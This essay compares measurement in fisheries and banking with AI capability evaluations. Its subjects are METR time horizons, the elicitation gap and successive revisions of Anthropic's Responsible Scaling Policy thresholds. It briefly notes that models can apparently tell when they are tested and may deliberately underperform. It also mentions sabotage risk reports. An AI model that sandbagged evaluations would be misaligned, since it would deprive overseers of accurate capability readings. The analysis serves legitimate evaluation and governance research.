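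Measurement also improves more easily when the thing being measured changes slowly. Water boiled the same way for Regnault as it had for the Royal Society's committee, so each generation could build on the last one's measurements. In New England, 10 of 14 fish stocks have produced fewer young fish since 2004 than before, so a model fitted to the earlier period will tend to predict too many. Banks change even faster, partly in response to the measurement itself, as their rush into held-to-maturity bonds showed.

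Finding an error built into a measurement method takes independent data, because repeating the method repeats the error. Research surveys exposed such an error for northern cod, and Behn and colleagues exposed one for German banks by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. A check may be only partly independent. Fish that move into the survey area can distort a research vessel's results, and the leverage ratio is independent of the risk weights but still depends on the accounting.

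Finally, somebody must have the authority to change the rule when the evidence goes against it. Canada's cod advisers lacked that authority in 1986. New England's managers tightened their targets after a judge ruled against them. The same authority can be used to loosen a rule, as Canada did when it lowered the limit for cod. Under the American rules in force before 2018, SVB would have had its first supervisory stress test in 2020 and would have had to start counting its losses on available-for-sale bonds that year. Congress raised the size threshold for the stricter standards, the Federal Reserve rewrote its rules to match in 2019, and SVB's first test moved to 2024.

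## What AI capability evaluations measure and how far off they can be

The best-known measure of what AI models can do, METR's time horizon, dates only from March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The leading score was about 50 minutes then and had risen to 27 hours by November 2026. Developers also use automatically scored tests and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps the people using it, to judge how close a model is to a capability threshold. These measures capture different things, and some tend to understate capability while others overstate it.

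### Automatically scored tests

A question set compares a model's answers with an answer key, as a proxy for knowledge such as how to fix a failed laboratory experiment. An automated task gives a model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and a program checks whether the model succeeded. The result is a proxy for the model's ability to do a piece of work unaided.

Low scores on question sets are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that gets basic virology wrong can hardly coach an amateur through making a virus, but one that answers everything correctly may still be unable to, because the amateur also needs materials, practical skill and a way of noticing what has gone wrong. Question sets are therefore good for ruling out danger only while models do badly on them.

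Many of these tests draw on academic benchmarks, which often lack basic safeguards. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers cannot tell a real difference from luck. If two models score 60% and 65% on different samples of 200 questions, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten if the models were equally able. The review covered academic benchmarks, many with no connection to safety, so it provides little direct evidence about the private tests that companies run before a release.

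### Uplift trials

Uplift trials are a practical version of Karnofsky's ideal experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to do a harmless task with or without a model and compare their results. They have run such trials on novices in biology laboratories and on professional programmers.

These trials need many people when success is rare. Suppose 5% of amateurs could complete a difficult procedure with the internet alone, and a model raises that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 435 people in each group. A trial with 50 in each would usually miss the difference, and a developer might take that result as reassurance.

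METR's trials with programmers ran into a different problem. They underestimated the models more as the models became more useful. Early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, and newer data suggest that later models speed them up considerably. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now calls the method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the trial will find no effect. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

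### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a person a second or so. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia took about a minute, writing a script to convert a data file took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program on specialized chips took eight hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person.

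Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. How long the machine takes does not count. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. A computer finds the h and β that best fit the passes and fails. The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

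Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Like other models, it occasionally failed very easy tasks. In a March analysis of its own errors, METR (2026) changed all the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.95 roughly reproduce the original and altered fits, respectively.

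| Human time for the task | Chance of success, actual results | Chance of success, easy failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |
| *50% horizon* | *12 hours* | *9 hours* |
| *80% horizon* | *1.2 hours* | *2.1 hours* |

The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons depend on the same two fitted parameters, so they are not independent estimates, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January. The curve's shape is a choice of convenience, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematics problems, found that a different curve ranked the models in nearly the same order and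 gave horizons of similar size.

### The November 2026 results

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the leading time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

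All of those tasks have answers that a program can check. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, and they did worse, though they are improving. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

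A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models partly by letting them practise on problems where a computer can reward a correct answer, which is harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a good estimate for one kind of work but a poor guide to the rest.

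### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

The most uncertain input is the time a human needs for each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. On the scale fisheries scientists use, *s* is 0.78 for one person's attempt and 1.05 for a guess, compared with 0.36 for the best-assessed Pacific stocks. Averaging four attempts would lower the first figure to 0.39. But 29% of the tasks have no usable timing, so an expert's estimate is used instead. Estimates are more common for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

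ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

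This happens because a constant error cancels out of a trend. If every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend goes wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Their times would then be short for the difficulty, which would make the strongest models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

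At 3.6 months per doubling, an error in the measured level can be converted into months of progress. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 4.3 months. The table converts other known sources of error in the same way. Most of its figures come from METR's March analysis, which focused on Opus 4.6.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human times | Factor of 2.3 either way | 4.3 |
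| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 |
| Choosing another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | 2.2 |
| Correcting for random noise in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 1.9 |
| Counting people who failed the task | 28% to 47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| A modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower | 1.2 |

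Some of these errors offset one another. Leaving out people who failed makes tasks look shorter than they are, because those who finish are likely to be faster. Random noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because tasks often rank among the longest due to overestimates. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering tasks that the previous model had mostly failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

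An error of a factor of 2.3 is a serious problem for a threshold stated in hours. If a rule required stronger safeguards at 40 hours and a model's measured horizon was 27 hours, its true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so nobody could tell whether it had crossed the threshold. But on the current trend, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 40 in about two months. By contrast, a cod stock that scientists had overestimated by two-thirds did not grow to the estimated size a few months later.

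In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) ask whether hours are the right unit. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

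Their correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. For the strongest models in the data, the different curves nearly coincide. They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling. The rise in ability is therefore better established than its conversion into human time.

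The translation into hours could fail again on longer tasks. METR's 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that. Studies cited by Nguyen and Fithian found that human time also predicts AI success poorly in some other fields, including video understanding and a broad range of paid work. A threshold of 200 hours, or one for laboratory work, would need its own evidence that hours are a meaningful measure there. Predictions of when AI will reach a threshold are also unreliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves that matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

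### The elicitation gap

Testers may not give a model the prompts, tools or time it needs to perform at its best. This elicitation gap biases scores downward, because a score can fall below the model's best performance but cannot exceed it, except through luck or memorized answers.

Researchers have known for several years that the gap can be large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tools and light additional training. Most raised a model's benchmark score by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

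InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level. Early teams reported that AI agents solved 29% and then 72% of them. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reports 95% with a simple design that let the agent plan, use ordinary tools and try several times. The teams used different models, so elicitation accounts for only part of the increase. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) isolates the effect of elicitation better by starting from a single agent. Eight hours of computing on one advanced chip raised that agent's score on the same puzzles by more than 40% over the baseline.

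That cost affects who could close the gap. A developer can control the settings of a model it deploys, but anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and a test of only the original version would not cover what they could achieve. Techniques also improve after the test, so a score of 60% may be accurate in January but understate what the same model can do with the tools people have by June.

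Repeated attempts are another way to get more from a model. If it solves a task 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, which is all an attacker needs if they can see whether an attack worked. But attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Simple retrying therefore helps less than it would with independent attempts, and changing the tools or the approach is likely to help more. For the same reason, testers learn less from running a model more times on the same tasks than the number of runs implies.

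It is hard to know how far a test result falls below what a model can do, because measuring the gap requires the better technique that the testers lacked. A developer can estimate a minimum by having a second team try to get better results from the model than the first team did. Models can also typically tell when they are being tested, according to METR, and a capable one may deliberately underperform.

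### When tests overstate what a model can do

Test scores can also overstate how well models would do at real work. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much paid work has neither. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness would affect estimates of how capable models are more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

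Time horizons also depend on whose working time METR measures. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on people with relevant skills but little knowledge of the particular project, so the horizons exaggerate how much work a model could take over from an experienced employee.

AI-written code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough to accept. METR reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

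Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest claim of this kind, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading model on 1 September. The companies' internal figures implied horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, more than a hundred times shorter. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, not from METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The 80% standard also widens the gap. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, no model can reach 80% on them. But none of the errors in the table above comes close to explaining a factor of 100, and most of the gap probably comes from differences between employees' work and benchmark tasks.

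Other benchmarks do not provide an independent check. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer in January 2026, later replied there to the argument that several benchmarks show a similar trend. He pointed out that many of them also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that companies train their models to do well on all of them. Benchmarks with the same faults can agree with one another and still be wrong. Company records of real work are a more useful check because they do not share those faults, though they have others, such as employees choosing which tasks to delegate.

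Whether a benchmark overstates danger depends on the type of threat. Breaking into a computer resembles a benchmark task, because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, try many times and ignore the failures. A model's score on hacking tasks may therefore carry over fairly well to weakly defended systems, and the bigger worry is the elicitation gap, meaning that the test may understate what the model can do. Making a biological weapon involves slow experiments, physical skill and ambiguous results, so a high score on written questions is more likely to exaggerate the threat. Applying the same correction for benchmark bias to both estimates would move one of them in the wrong direction.

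### A target that outruns its measures

AI models improve faster than people can build tests for them. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a developer who needs a year to prepare safeguards would have to start when the measured horizon was about a tenth of the dangerous level, and earlier still to allow for measurement error. Gulf of Maine cod assessors took four years to find the error in their 2008 estimate, and a model that developers test today will be obsolete long before that. Progress may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated in its study of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

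Tests also saturate, unlike fish surveys. Models solve so much of a test that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. It failed so few tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the crossing point ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

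Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, with Opus 4.6 already at 12 hours, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours on tasks like those in the suite. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the first forecast, but it came from new and harder tasks. That makes it hard to compare with earlier figures, and it can't settle which forecast was better.

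METR could have used the overlap between its first two suites to check one against the other, and the doubling time from 2019 was 196 days on both. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the pre-2023 models kept their old scores in the comparison. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications.

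Longer tests also take a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and at the present rate the leading horizon would double in about four months, before one person could finish. Cotra suspects the concept of a time horizon may not apply at all to work that takes people weeks, because a team can divide a month-long project into shorter pieces and a group of AI agents might do the same. The total human time would then be a poor measure of how hard the project was.

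AI testers have one advantage over bank examiners and fisheries scientists. They can freeze a model and repeat a test on it thousands of times, varying the prompts and tools, whereas nobody can rerun a fishing season with a smaller fleet. This makes noise easy to measure and would let a second team look for a gap that the first missed.

Bank failures provided real outcomes to check capital ratios against, but repeating an AI evaluation provides no such outcomes. Software companies can increasingly compare test scores with real work, so METR's time horizons may become much better calibrated. For weapons, testers can check only individual steps, such as whether a novice using a model completes a harmless laboratory procedure, and must judge how much success on those steps raises the chance of an attack.

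## AI thresholds that could not be clearly read, 2023–2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had to make such judgements since it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow over time because the company logs each revision with its reasons, and by July 2026 it had published nine versions. The company expected its models to reach recognizable levels of danger, and at each level it would strengthen its safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. In practice it often could not tell whether a model had reached a level.

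### A buffer nobody could calculate

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 (ASL-2) was for the models of the time and level 3 (ASL-3) for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

The policy also included a buffer. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The warning time depends on the pace of progress. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a factor of six is about ten months of progress. At twice that pace, it is about five months.

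After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own rules. It had not designed its tests in one area around the sixfold buffer, because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the factor of six and asked its testers for informal estimates instead, because it judged the science too immature to determine the buffer's size. Fisheries managers can calculate a buffer only when they know roughly how large their errors are, and Anthropic did not know that about its tests.

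The same revision required Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Previously, they had run tests fixed in advance and acted on high scores, so a weak test could leave a dangerous model with light safeguards. Under the revised method, a weak test makes it harder to argue that a model is safe, so stronger safeguards are more likely. The 1994 whaling procedure similarly puts the burden of doubt on whalers.

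The revision also loosened one threshold. The 2023 policy called for ASL-3 safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not need them. Reaching that level would now lead to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them.

### Biology and the safeguards of May 2025

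Anthropic's main biological threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models without having established that they had crossed this threshold. The safeguards include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft.

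Anthropic (2026) later described the evidence as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a biology laboratory to find out more, but called the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

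The delay does more damage to reassuring results than to worrying ones. If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, the finding stays useful because the next model will probably help at least as much. If a trial finds little help, the result applies to a model that people may have stopped using. Quick question sets are reassuring only while models do badly on them. Once models pass, a developer has no fast way to show that a new model is safe, and a slow trial can only confirm danger.

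The Basel backtest has a yellow zone for similar doubt, in which a bank's capital requirement rises in steps. Anthropic's policy had no intermediate step for biology, so the company had to choose between the ASL-2 safeguards and the full ASL-3 set. It chose the full set and found the burden reasonable.

That month Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state had recruited them. The company argued that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards, and that theft of a model would add little to it. That may be right, but a developer that revises a required response in the month it adopts it will find it harder to convince outsiders that the rule is binding.

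A second biological threshold, for new kinds of weapon, has changed more. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help a moderately well-funded team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has covered models that could stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit to produce a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires more help from the model and less damage from the weapon, so a test result below the old threshold may be weak evidence about whether a model meets the new one.

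### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes that policy as including a commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

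Measurement was one of three reasons Anthropic gave. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and evaluation science could not provide definitive answers. Anthropic's own uncertainty also made it harder to persuade others to act. The second reason was political, because governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. The third was that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

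The argument is also that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the careless developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Better tests would have dealt with only the first of these reasons. If an evaluation had shown beyond doubt that a model needed safeguards no company could build, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued and governments did nothing, so clear measurement would have brought on the conflict sooner. Immature indicators explain why the thresholds failed to persuade anyone outside the company, but not why Anthropic gave up the promise to act alone.

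Some critics objected less to the reasoning than to its timing. Advocates of if-then commitments had suggested that early ones include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a competitor outside the system was close to building more capable models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *responsible scaling policy v3* accepted that idea but recalled that Anthropic employees had not described their own policy as conditional on what other companies did. Supporters of the new policy doubted that any voluntary policy could keep the risk low, and thought the old one had harmful side effects that would grow as models improved.

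The new policy did add some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version. Anthropic must also publish safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and grade its own progress towards them. It still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor in building a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

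### What counts as doubling the pace of research

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten the threshold.

| Date | Wording of the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
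| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research work, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, with AI plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration likely; or its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |

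Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, a step much like the one the threshold would have required. As with biology, Anthropic adopted a safeguard because it was unsure and the burden was manageable.

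The April clarification separated two very different readings. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress packs two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

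Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because they find the easiest improvements first. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the figure is nine. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the same model implies that algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and capabilities about 1.2 times as fast. So a developer could have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February sentence and been far from it on the other.

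Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models speed them up about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, on a subject on which METR had already found that people struggle to answer accurately.

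The July revision addressed another ambiguity, which was whether the threshold is met when AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, then AI has doubled the pace of progress but the trend is flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and a flat trend could stay flat. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

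Both clarifications settled an open question in a way that makes the threshold harder to cross. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz also thinks a developer would probably act on an obviously risky model that had technically stayed below the threshold. Mowshowitz would rather see companies honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count.

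### METR's measurement of the pace

The best outside evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

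Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) give the results.

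| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-defined tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

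The index alone cannot show whether the rate has doubled. If the error is roughly lognormal, an estimate of 1.9 with that interval leaves about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. To miss a real doubling only 5% of the time, a rule would have to trigger at an estimate of about 1.5. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own estimate was already at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment became public. A threshold with that buffer would have triggered by then. Anthropic had dropped its numerical buffer two years earlier, and its policy had no margin between the trigger and the doubling it was meant to detect.

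METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. Version 3.4 compares the present rate with the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 may not be that period, and the mismatch could make the estimate too high or too low.

- If some earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6.
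- If AI was already adding 10% to the pace during METR's baseline, it rises to about 2.1.

The second effect was probably small for most of METR's baseline period, since early-2025 models slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's own trial. The February wording used a third baseline, 2018 to 2024. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 and every 3.6 months recently, which gives a ratio of 1.9 on roughly that baseline, but they cover all developers and mostly software.

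The units do not match either. The policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole, while the index measures tasks with clear answers, where models have been improving fastest. The policy's example uses effective compute. By that measure, twice as many index points a year means twice the rate of progress only if each point takes the same amount of effective compute to gain, and nobody has shown that.

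The other condition is that AI is a substantial cause. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This condition is easier to meet because the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible.

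Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, because the case for a steady acceleration relies on scores from models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so its hopes or expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

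Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of the July wording, because the best estimate is close to a doubling, AI's role is more than plausible, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to stop the acceleration over the next year. The same evidence would not have met a rule that required proof that the rate had already doubled.

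### What Anthropic concluded

When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August 2026, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because models now solved so much of its most concrete tests that the scores no longer showed improvement.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*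 (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position within eight days, while preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it told investors in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The 26 October version did not include this warning, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had noticed past accelerations only after they happened, and that it might rewrite the policy. In another amendment on 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

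The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The July wording makes this possible because it applies to the pace of progress, whereas the February wording applied to what a model could do.

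A rate of progress is a slow indicator, much as reported capital was for American banks in 2008. METR needed a year of scores to estimate the new rate, which was double the old one, so that year contained two years of progress at the old rate. The policy avoids some of this delay by letting Anthropic act on what it expects, but the finding then depends on a forecast that outsiders cannot easily check. In November, Anthropic used that freedom to declare the threshold met when it could have waited for better evidence, contrary to Mowshowitz's prediction.

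Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's plans include stronger security research, detailed records of all important AI development, tests of whether the company's models have dangerous goals, and outside review of its risk reports. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

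## Developers testing their own models, and the repairs that worked elsewhere

Anthropic decided for itself whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research. Large banks have been in a similar position since the 1990s, when regulators began letting them use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements.

| | Large bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the measure | The bank, with its supervisor's approval | The developer, usually under a policy it wrote |
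| Who pays when the reading is high | The bank, which must hold more capital | The developer, which must add safeguards or delay a release |
| Who can check it | Supervisors with a legal right to the bank's records | Outsiders the developer lets in, and anyone who tests the released model |
| Who bears the cost of a reading that is too low | Shareholders, then the deposit insurance fund | Mostly people outside the company |

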